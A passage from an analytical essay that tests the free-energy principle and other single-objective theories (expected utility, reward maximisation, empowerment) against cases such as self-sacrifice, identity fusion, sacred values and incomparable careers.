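Other proponents might say the relevant system is the group. *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* extends the principle from thermostats and viruses to "civilisations of humans". Human cells die all the time in ways that keep the body healthy, and a movement might likewise last because some members are willing to die for it.

*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) reports that active inference models can generate collective behaviour. In those models, each individual minimises its own free energy, and the group's behaviour results from what the individuals do. A modeller still has to explain why one individual would die for the others. Selection can favour a cell that dies for the rest of the body because the body's cells are almost genetically identical, but that explanation doesn't extend to members of a political movement, who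 are mostly unrelated.

The theory also leaves unclear which group should count. The hunger striker belongs to a movement, a family and a nation. Her family would hold together better if she ate, and her government may think the nation would too. A principle that applies to systems of every size doesn't determine which group she will serve.

Some groups destroy themselves. Whitehouse's examples of self-sacrifice include the followers of Jim Jones, more than 900 of whom died in Guyana in 1978. Many of them, including about 300 children, had no choice. Those who died willingly were not helping their community to persist, because their deaths ended it.

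### Kiefer's claim that selfishness is learned

The replies so far start from the assumption that organisms fundamentally try to persist, so they are attempts to find something that persists when a person dies. The philosopher Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, rejects this assumption. His main subject is whether an artificial system could share human values rather than only behave as though it did, and to answer this he asks what makes a living thing value anything at all.

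His answer depends on free energy being an energy term minus an entropy term. Minimising it therefore means making entropy as large as an organism's body, drives and knowledge allow. The expression for risk given earlier has the same form, since it falls as an agent's predictions become more spread out. If four states are equally desirable, a plan that leads to one of them for certain has a risk of 1.39 nats, while a plan that makes all four equally likely has a risk of 0. When no state is preferred to any other, only entropy matters. Kiefer suggests treating the whole universe as an agent of this kind, for which minimising free energy is just the second law of thermodynamics.

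Kiefer compares life to a fire. Someone who builds a fire arranges the logs and supplies a spark, but the burning was possible all along and, once started, keeps itself going. Living bodies are far more elaborate arrangements through which energy flows, and Kiefer calls life a "higher-order fire". On this view, the activity comes first and each species is a form it has taken. A species' drives are a general tendency to spread out energy, shaped by that species' constraints.

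Kiefer therefore reverses biologists' usual question of how some animals evolved to be unselfish. He replaces the selfish gene with a "selfless void" that tends towards variety, and describes selfishness as a "learned behavior" of life as such. In his account, life preserves any particular form only contingently, as if out of momentum. Creatures avoid pain and death because their bodies are like hollows in a landscape of free energy, and leaving a hollow means climbing to higher free energy.

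Kiefer also sees no reason in principle why motivation must rest on evolved drives. When people change their habits, they change the levels at which their bodies regulate themselves. Meditation can alter how they direct attention, and under the right conditions even an innate fear response can change permanently. He concludes that no level of control in a living system is strictly unchangeable. He thinks entropy explains how people can go beyond their evolved drives, because it keeps pushing them to explore.

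Kiefer draws his account of sacrifice from Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought a single blind will to live was at work in every creature and turned against itself in self-sacrifice. Kiefer is less gloomy. He sees virtue in giving up, and notes that a cancer maintains its own structure at all costs. On Kiefer's account, a person who gives up her life is freed from an "addiction" to one instance of life, without rejecting life itself.

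He finds support in Buddhist, Stoic and Kantian ethics, which all value conduct that doesn't depend on particular attachments. He answers his question about artificial systems in the same way. Ordinary computers are built to suppress random fluctuations in their hardware, whereas living things use them to form beliefs and desires. He concludes that programs on ordinary computers have no real motives, and that only systems with the right physical make-up could share human values in the "deep" sense.

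This removes the paradox, since an organism's death is no longer an exception to what life basically does. But Kiefer's argument depends on the free energy of thermodynamics and the free energy of inference being the same quantity in living things, up to a choice of units. He adopts this as a working hypothesis, whereas Gottwald and Braun keep the two apart, as does *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*.

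Even if Kiefer is right, entropy doesn't clearly favour sacrifice. He cites a theory in which agents try to keep their own future paths as varied as possible. If a woman chooses each day among ten equally likely activities, every further day of life adds 2.3 nats of entropy to her future. Death adds none, so an agent of this kind would try to stay alive. The entropy of the universe as a whole doesn't clearly favour sacrifice either, because a living person turns food into heat for decades, which spreads out more energy than her body could release if she died young.

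The hunger striker is also an odd example of freedom from attachment. She holds to one principle more firmly than most people hold to anything, while Kiefer recommends a Zen-like reluctance to cling to principles. He also treats specific values as constraints, like drives. On that view, her vow is a second constraint that outweighs her drive to eat, as in the earlier comparison of 5 nats with 3.

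Kiefer admits that, by his criteria, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. He says agreement on politics or taste depends on similarities in culture and learning history, about which his paper "does not have much to say". Yet culture and learning history would have to explain why one prisoner fasts for a cause while the prisoner in the next cell eats.

### Fusion and sacred values

Social psychologists have studied that difference. William Swann, Ángel Gómez and their colleagues introduced identity fusion in 2009, with a test in which participants choose between pictures of a small circle labelled "me" and a larger one for the group, overlapping by different amounts. People who choose the picture with the small circle entirely inside the large one count as fused. *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* reports that 41 per cent of participants in the original study were fused, compared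 with over 70 per cent of its own sample of activists at demonstrations.

Researchers then ask what people would do for the group. *Cognitive Inflexibility Predicts Extremist Attitudes* quotes one of the standard items, in which participants rate their agreement with "I would sacrifice my life if it saved another group member's life." In a 2010 study in Spain, Swann and colleagues asked whether people would give their lives to save five compatriots from a runaway trolley. About three quarters of the fused participants said they would, compared with about a quarter of the others.

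People risk nothing by saying this, so a study from the 2011 war in Libya is more informative. Whitehouse, Swann and two colleagues surveyed 179 members of revolutionary battalions, many of whose comrades had died. They were much more strongly bonded to their own battalions than to revolutionaries or supporters in general. When they had to choose the one group they were most fused with, nearly half of the frontline fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with just over a quarter of those in support roles. Combat may have strengthened the fighters' bonds with their battalions, or the men who were already most fused may have volunteered for the front.

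Whitehouse thinks fusion can arise from shared ordeals or a sense of shared biology. *Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* reports an experiment in which reminding people in Boston of the 2013 marathon bombing increased fusion among those who had experienced it badly. The effect may fade, judging by the title of a 2025 paper, *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*. As evidence for biology, Whitehouse cites a study in which identical twins reported more fusion with each other than non-identical twins did.

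Whitehouse argues that love of the group, rather than ideology, leads people to die for it. In a survey of Palestinian Muslims, support for suicide attacks was more common among those who went to the mosque more often, but not among those who prayed more often. The philosopher Boudry (2018), in *Dying for your group, or for your ideas?*, replies that fusion with a group does not explain people who die for sincerely held beliefs, as in jihadi terrorism and some cults. The criminologist Adam Lankford doubts that many suicide attackers are sacrificing themselves. He thinks they may be suicidal people who have found a socially approved way to die. Whitehouse acknowledges that attackers who succeed cannot be interviewed, and that those who fail may not give reliable answers.

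In *What Sustains Wars*, the anthropologist Atran (2025) gives values a larger role. He calls a value "sacred" if people refuse to trade it for any amount of material benefit. In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees and students about hypothetical peace deals. Among people who held the disputed issue sacred, adding money to a deal increased support for violent opposition to it, while adding a symbolic concession from the other side reduced that support.

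These results are hard to explain with a model that adds up preferences. Suppose that without payment, accepting a deal scores 2 nats worse than rejecting it, and that the money is worth 1 nat. Offering the money should reduce the gap to 1 nat, but in the study it made people more hostile. A modeller can add an outcome, "I sold it for money", that people prefer to avoid by 3 nats, which makes the gap 4 nats. This is reasonable psychology, but the modeller would not have known to add this outcome without the experiment.

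In 2017, Gómez, Atran and colleagues published studies of fighters on the front line against the Islamic State in Iraq, along with online studies of Spanish civilians. The most committed fighters were ready to give up even their families for their sacred values. Atran also describes research in 35 Spanish prisons, where jihadists remained fused with their group but would sacrifice more for their values than for the group. Whitehouse objects that the usual tests of whether a value is sacred already ask about willingness to sacrifice for it. Some of the link between sacred values and willingness to sacrifice is therefore built into the questionnaires.

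Brain scans avoid part of that problem. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, scanned 30 Pakistani men in Barcelona who supported a militant group associated with Al Qaeda. While the men rated how willing they were to fight and die for each value, brain areas linked to weighing gains against losses were less active for sacred values than for others. That might mean the men don't subtract 3 from 5 at all, and that the sacred value raises the probability of a plan directly, as the red light did. But lower activity in a brain area is weak evidence about what someone is thinking. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* also warns that researchers chose the men in such studies for their extremism, so the results may not apply to other people.

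*Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* (Pretus, Hamid and colleagues, 2018) reports brain scans of 38 young men of Moroccan origin in Spain, taken after a computer game in which the other players either included them or stopped throwing them the ball. The men who had been left out became more willing to fight for values that they did not hold sacred. A drive to belong could explain this, since people who feel rejected by one group may commit more firmly to another group's values.

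Together, the studies favour the reply that a learned preference can outweigh a bodily one. Fusion supports the idea that many people think of themselves as part of a larger self, and it may explain some of the vow's weight. But the most committed people seem to put their values above their group, which is hard to explain if the group is the self they are preserving. None of the studies tests whether the group is the relevant system, or whether entropy underlies motivation.

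No free-energy model predicted these findings either. The researchers drew their hypotheses from social psychology, anthropology and evolutionary theory, and a free-energy theorist could only write the results into a preference distribution afterwards. A fairer test could use a harmless fast, such as the daytime fast of Ramadan. Before it began, researchers would measure how strongly each person wants food when hungry, how fused they are with their community and whether the fast is sacred to them. They would then use the model to predict who would break the fast early and on which day. If the model predicted this better than the questionnaires alone, the free-energy part of the explanation would have added something.

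## What follows for theories that give an agent a single objective?

Active inference can describe the nurse, her sister and the hunger striker with one equation. Critics count this against the theory, because an objective that fits whatever a person does cannot explain why she does one thing rather than another. Economists and reinforcement learning researchers also often describe an agent as pursuing a single quantity, so the criticism matters for their theories too.

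### The charge of emptiness

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes accepts that the human cortex predicts its input and learns from its errors, but he objects to the free-energy principle as a theory of the whole brain. Its proponents call it a tautology, so anything they derive from it must also follow directly from its premises, which are roughly that an organism keeps its body intact and its internal conditions stable. The principle is therefore optional, and Byrnes asks whether it is useful.

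Some tautologies are useful, such as Noether's theorem, which links every continuous symmetry in the laws of physics to a quantity that stays constant. A physicist who tried to prove without the theorem that an undisturbed molecule in space keeps its angular momentum would end up writing something very like the theorem's proof. Byrnes knows of no claim about how the brain works that would similarly lead people to rederive the free-energy principle.

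He thinks the principle can make even simple things harder to understand, such as two thermostats wired to the same heater. Suppose they are set to 18 and 20 degrees, and the heater runs only when both call for heat. Anyone who thinks of them as switches can see that the room will settle at about 18 degrees, or at about 20 if either thermostat alone can start the heater. Active inference describes the thermostats as "predicting" 18 and 20 degrees, and combining two equally precise predictions in the usual way gives 19. A modeller could add the wiring and get the right answer, but only after working out how the switches behave.

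Byrnes also has a quick test for claims about what the principle implies. If you can imagine a very simple thing that keeps itself intact and doesn't do X, then the principle doesn't imply that organisms do X. A bacterium keeps itself intact without taking up a vocation, so the principle alone cannot imply that a person will take one up, let alone choose nursing.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that one could say much the same about Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of the laws of motion that covers both atoms and stars. Byrnes answered that physicists who try to avoid Hamiltonian mechanics keep running into it. He added that nobody claims stars burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics, since that depends on what stars are made of. By the same reasoning, a free-energy theorist who says that people learn values "in order to minimise free energy" is making a further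 assumption about people.

### Judging a principle by its models

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* argues that scientists use principles to build models and then test the models with experiments. Its main example is a 2022 experiment in which Brett Kagan and colleagues connected living neurons in a dish to the video game *Pong*. Following active inference, the researchers gave the cells predictable stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and unpredictable stimulation when it missed. The cells' play improved within five minutes, and cells in the control conditions did not improve in the same way.

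This is better evidence than a model fitted to behaviour afterwards, because the theory suggested what would work as a penalty. But the result may be explained without free energy. Random stimulation may disrupt whatever pattern of connections led to a miss, while the patterns that lead to hits survive. The experiment also tested an aversion to unpredictable input, which the theory attributes to every agent. A model of the two sisters would have to give one a goal that the other lacks, and the experiment did not do this with its dishes of neurons.

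Many philosophers of biology would still object that explaining what a living thing does requires identifying its components and showing how they work together. The free-energy principle specifies no components, because it is meant to apply to bacteria, brains and societies alike. Proponents can answer that the brain minimises free energy through predictive coding, but other procedures could also minimise it, the evidence for predictive coding is inconclusive, and bacteria have no neurons to carry it out. Even if the evidence were conclusive, the explanation would come from predictive coding rather than from the free-energy principle.

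Other philosophers of biology object that nobody can list an organism's possible states in advance, because evolution and history keep creating new ones. This is especially a problem for values. In 1300, no one could have assigned a probability to working in an intensive care unit, because no one had the concept. A modeller today can add that outcome to a nurse's preference distribution, but having to add it shows that much of the explanation comes from history.

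Despite these objections, the free energy principle could still serve as an idealisation, which is the defence Klein allowed, or as a constraint on more detailed explanations, but neither role makes it a theory of what people want.

### The comparison with behaviourism

Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *The utilitarian brain*, compare the free-energy principle with Skinner's behaviourism, as Sun and Firestone had done. Hemmatian and colleagues stress, however, that Skinner tried to reduce thinking to reward, whereas free-energy theorists try to reduce reward to prediction. They also worry that "expectation" is coming to be used as loosely as Skinner used "reinforcement".

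Many people have died for political ideals they thought hopeless, so they were not pursuing the outcome they considered most likely. A theorist could reply that they expected to be "good fighters" for their cause. But if any goal can count as an expectation under some description, the theory no longer predicts which goals people will have.

Hemmatian and colleagues also reject the suggestion that people value outcomes only for the information they bring. They point to motivated forgetting, in which people suppress unpleasant memories and so become less certain about the past. Similarly, most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited disorder, decline to be tested for the gene. The child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of carrying it, so the result would provide 0.69 nats of information. A modeller can explain the refusal with a strong preference against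 bad news, but that is a preference for something other than information.

These arguments work against theories that try to do without preferences. Hemmatian and colleagues explicitly exempt models with a separate preference distribution, which now include most active inference models. Their own proposal scores an action with two terms:

value = α × (expected gain in utility) − β × (divergence)

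The divergence measures the difference between the outcomes the agent expects if it acts and those it expects if it doesn't. The weights α and β can change with the situation, and researchers are supposed to estimate them from behaviour.

The charge of emptiness could also apply to this formula. Suppose a familiar restaurant offers a gain of 1 with a divergence of 0.1, and a new one offers a gain of 2 with a divergence of 1.5. If both weights are 0.5, the familiar restaurant scores higher, at 0.45 to 0.25. If gain is weighted at 0.8 and divergence at 0.2, the new one scores higher, at 1.30 to 0.78. A researcher who sets the weights after seeing the choice can therefore explain either. Researchers could avoid this only by estimating the weights from some choices and using them to predict others. Hemmatian and colleagues leave the details to a later paper. They suggest that utility comes from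 pleasure and pain as evolution has shaped them, but this accounts for thirst better than for nursing.

### Expected utility

Economists have faced the same charge. If whatever a person chooses must have had the highest utility for her, the claim that people maximise utility is empty. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it more content by considering choices between gambles. They proved that a person ranks gambles by their expected utility if her preferences meet four conditions:

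- Completeness. Given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she finds some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B.
- Independence. If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that offers A to one that offers B, when the gambles have the same odds and are otherwise identical.

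The proof also shows how to measure utility. Suppose the nurse likes working on her ward best, being unemployed least, and teaching in between. We can give the ward a utility of 1 and unemployment a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between teaching for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the ward and a 30 per cent chance of unemployment, teaching has a utility of 0.7. Her sister might like teaching best and the ward least. Both women can meet all four conditions, so the theorem gives each of them a utility function without explaining why their preferences differ.

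The conditions do rule out some behaviour. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described pairs of gambles in which many people's choices break the independence condition. Expected utility theory can therefore be wrong about how people choose, even though it doesn't specify what they want.

Active inference can be specific in the same way, because it conflicts with the independence condition. The hungry animal violated that condition by preferring an 80 per cent chance of food to a certain meal. Anyone who meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and prefers being fed to being unfed, must prefer a certain meal to any gamble that might leave them unfed.

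A researcher could test this difference on people. Suppose a man chooses tea over coffee six times out of ten. Under the usual rule for choosing plans, his preference distribution gives tea 0.6 and coffee 0.4. He then chooses between a certain cup of tea and a draw that gives tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. The certain tea has a risk of 0.51 nats, while the draw matches his preferences and has a risk of zero, so the rule predicts that he will take the certain tea 38 per cent of the time. An expected utility model with the same amount of randomness also has him choose tea over coffee six times out of ten, but it predicts that he will take the certain tea 54 per cent of the time.

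A hundred such choices would usually be enough to tell these two models apart. Many active inference models have a parameter for how consistently the agent follows its scores, and the researcher would then need draws with several different odds. Either way, the researcher would have fixed the model's predictions before the man chose. If those predictions were accurate, that would be good evidence that expected free energy describes how he weighs outcomes, but it would not explain why he likes tea.

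### Is reward enough?

In reinforcement learning, the single objective is reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that abilities such as perception, language and social understanding can all develop because they help an agent obtain more reward in a complex environment. It also suggests that the choice of reward may matter little for developing these abilities. An agent rewarded for each round pebble it collected might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand the tides and persuade people to help.

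The pebble collector might become very intelligent, but it would still want only pebbles. It could understand the people on the beach very well and still care about them only as a source of help. The hypothesis is about how an agent acquires abilities, so even if it is true, an explanation of values has to start with where the reward comes from.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number cannot do everything Silver and colleagues claim it can. They argue that animals have several kinds of reward and that researchers should represent reward as a list of numbers, one for each objective.

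Adding up objectives can rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose a nurse can achieve everything she wants for her patients and nothing for her family, the reverse, or a compromise that achieves 0.4 of what she wants for each. If she gives the two objectives weights that add up to 1, the compromise always scores 0.4, while one of the extremes scores at least 0.5, so she never chooses the compromise. But if she multiplies the two achievements, the compromise scores 0.16 and both extremes score zero. Since the product is also a single number, the example counts against adding objectives, not against scalar reward in general.

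A better reason for keeping objectives separate is that priorities change, as Vamplew and colleagues persuasively argue. The sodium-starved rats, for example, could not have relied on one stored value for the lever. But someone still has to choose the objectives, just as someone has to choose a single reward.

### Objectives without a chosen goal

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing a goal at all. One of their proposals is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later observe. Formally, it is

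empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; later observation)

where I is the mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about the other. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could distribute its choices among its possible actions.

Suppose an agent can try to move one square in any of four directions and can see where it ends up. In an open space, its moves lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so it can end up in only three squares and its empowerment is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Its empowerment is zero in a hole it cannot leave, or on ice so slippery that every move gives the same odds of ending up in each square.

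An agent that seeks empowerment will avoid the hole without first falling in, as long as it knows it could not climb out. This is an advantage over the agents that learned their preferences by counting, some of which came to like the hole. Empowerment might also explain why people with very different aims all want health, money and education. Commitment is harder to explain. A woman who promises to spend ten years at a village clinic deliberately gives up options, which lowers her empowerment unless the clinic opens up others.

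In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) argues that empowerment and active inference are both ways of maximising entropy under constraints. An agent that maximises empowerment, for instance, seeks observations that are varied but under its control. He applies the same analysis to the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to make its future actions and states as varied as possible.

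In simulations of this principle, the modeller usually represents death as a state in which nothing more can happen, so its entropy is zero. Kiefer calls this unrealistic because a body that dies and decays moves into states of much higher entropy. If an agent cared only about entropy, death ought to attract it. It avoids death in the simulations because the modeller has separated the agent from its environment and counts the variety of that agent's own actions. Kiefer concludes that a constraint in favour of the agent's continued existence was present from the start.

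The same question arises about the preference distribution in active inference. Kiefer calls it a kind of intrinsic motivation but says that in practice it works much like a reward function that a modeller has chosen. He adds that a separate distribution isn't essential, because in some formulations the agent's ordinary model of the world, averaged over its possible actions, also serves as its preferences. But this seems to bring back the problem of the woman on her way to a party. If she gets drunk at most parties, her ordinary model makes drunkenness probable, so on this formulation she ought to prefer it.

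| Objective | What the formula determines | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | How to rank gambles consistently | The person's preferences |
| Reward | Which plans bring the most reward | The source of the reward |
| Empowerment | A preference for situations the agent can control in many ways | The agent's actions, its senses and how far ahead it looks |
| Maximum occupancy | A preference for varied actions and states | The boundary of the agent and what counts as its death |
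| Expected free energy | How to weigh preferred outcomes against information | The preferences and the model of the world |

Empowerment and maximum occupancy need the fewest outside assumptions, but they also explain the least about particular goals. They can explain why an agent would rather be alive and free than dead or trapped, but not the differences between the two sisters, who are both alive and free.

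### Replacing expected free energy

Proponents often present expected free energy as a consequence of variational free energy, which suggests that an active inference agent could not have any other objective. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) tested this by separating a version of the theory that Friston and his collaborators published in 2015 into four components: how the agent updates its beliefs, the approximations that make this practicable, the objective it uses to score actions, and how it selects an action. They found that empowerment, or one of several other motivations, can replace expected free energy as the objective while the other three components stay in place.

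Suppose a hungry forager can enter a thicket, where it will certainly find food but be stuck for the rest of the day, or a clearing, which has no food but four open paths. If its preferences are 0.9 for being fed and 0.1 for being unfed, the risk is 0.11 nats in the thicket and 2.30 in the clearing, so a forager that minimises expected free energy enters the thicket. Empowerment is zero in the thicket and 1.39 nats in the clearing, so a forager that maximises empowerment enters the clearing. Both foragers have the same beliefs and arrive at them in the same way.

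This result is mathematical, and Biehl and colleagues leave to later research whether agents with other motivations would be as biologically plausible. Evolution might still have given brains the objective of minimising expected free energy. But scientists would have to establish that by studying brains, because a commitment to Bayesian belief-updating doesn't settle what an agent will pursue.

### Values that people cannot compare

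Any theory with a single objective assumes that a person can rank everything she cares about on one scale. Philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have argued that she sometimes cannot. Suppose a woman of eighteen is choosing between nursing and music and thinks neither would be better. If she valued them equally, an extra £500 a year for nursing would lead her to choose it. But the extra money may make no difference to her. In that case she neither preferred one career nor valued them equally, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness condition.

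Some proponents of active inference reply that this is a problem only for theories that measure everything by utility. In active inference, they say, an agent's preferences are log probabilities that cover every aspect of an outcome. Preferences and information share a unit, the nat, so the agent can compare them.

This explains how to weigh information against outcomes once the agent has a preference distribution. But the objection was that the woman has no complete ranking of outcomes, and a preference distribution always contains one, because it gives each pair of outcomes a definite ratio of probabilities. If it gives both careers a probability of 0.3, and the extra pay raises nursing to 0.33, the model predicts that she will choose nursing 52 per cent of the time. Few people choose a career more than once or twice, so nobody could observe such a small change. Her behaviour is therefore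 equally compatible with the model and with her having no single scale.

In the studies of sacred values, offers of money made people more hostile to a deal. This finding is even harder to reconcile with the reply.

A modeller could represent the eighteen-year-old's indecision better by giving her two preference distributions. One makes nursing twice as probable as music, and the other makes music twice as probable as nursing. She prefers a career only if both distributions favour it. If the extra pay multiplies the ratio of nursing to music by 1.1 in each distribution, the ratios become 2.2 and 0.55, so the distributions disagree and she still cannot decide. If a much larger sum tripled the original ratios, they would be 6 and 1.5, and she would choose nursing. This fits what she says about herself, but she no longer has a single objective. When the distributions disagree, something else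 has to settle the choice, such as a friend's advice or the date of an audition.

Some people sympathetic to active inference have similar doubts. According to *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, the main threat to the theory is that most cognitive systems cannot fit all their beliefs into one coherent structure. Preferences count as beliefs in active inference, so they would face the same difficulty. Hemmatian and colleagues, following the economist Amartya Sen, recommend treating utility as having several dimensions, although their own formula uses a single number.

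### Description, mechanism and source

The claim that people have a single objective could mean that one formula describes their choices, that their brains compute one quantity, or that all their goals come from one source.

The argument about incomparable values and the test with tea and coffee both concern how to describe choices. If people lack a complete ranking, no single score describes them exactly, though one might still be a good approximation for everyday decisions. The objection that such theories are empty is also mainly about description, and a theorist can answer it by specifying a model before looking at the choices.

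Byrnes separately argues that the brain needs at least partly different processes for learning what to expect and learning what to do, even if one equation covers both. If you expect a ball to bounce and it doesn't, your senses immediately show you what you should have predicted. But if you act and things go badly, nothing shows you which action would have been best. Hemmatian and colleagues similarly point out that neuroscientists distinguish brain systems that represent possible outcomes from systems that evaluate them.

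*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* accepts that the brain probably carries out the two jobs separately, but argues that scientists should also study how they work together, because perception is useless to an animal that cannot act. This is a fair answer, since the heart and lungs work differently but together supply the body with oxygen. Evidence of separate processes therefore rules out a single mechanism, but the processes could still serve a single function.

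Neither kind of evidence shows where a person's goals come from. The reply to Byrnes gives up the claim that the free-energy principle can explain their origin. It argues that it is more coherent to treat an agent's preferences as a starting assumption of active inference, and points out that rival theories of agency need assumptions that are no less arbitrary. This defends active inference against reinforcement learning, which has to assume a reward, but neither theory then explains the nurse's vocation.

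All of her values might have developed from a few innate drives, even if she now weighs them separately and cannot always compare them. To find out, a researcher would have to trace how she came to have each value, starting before she first saw a hospital.
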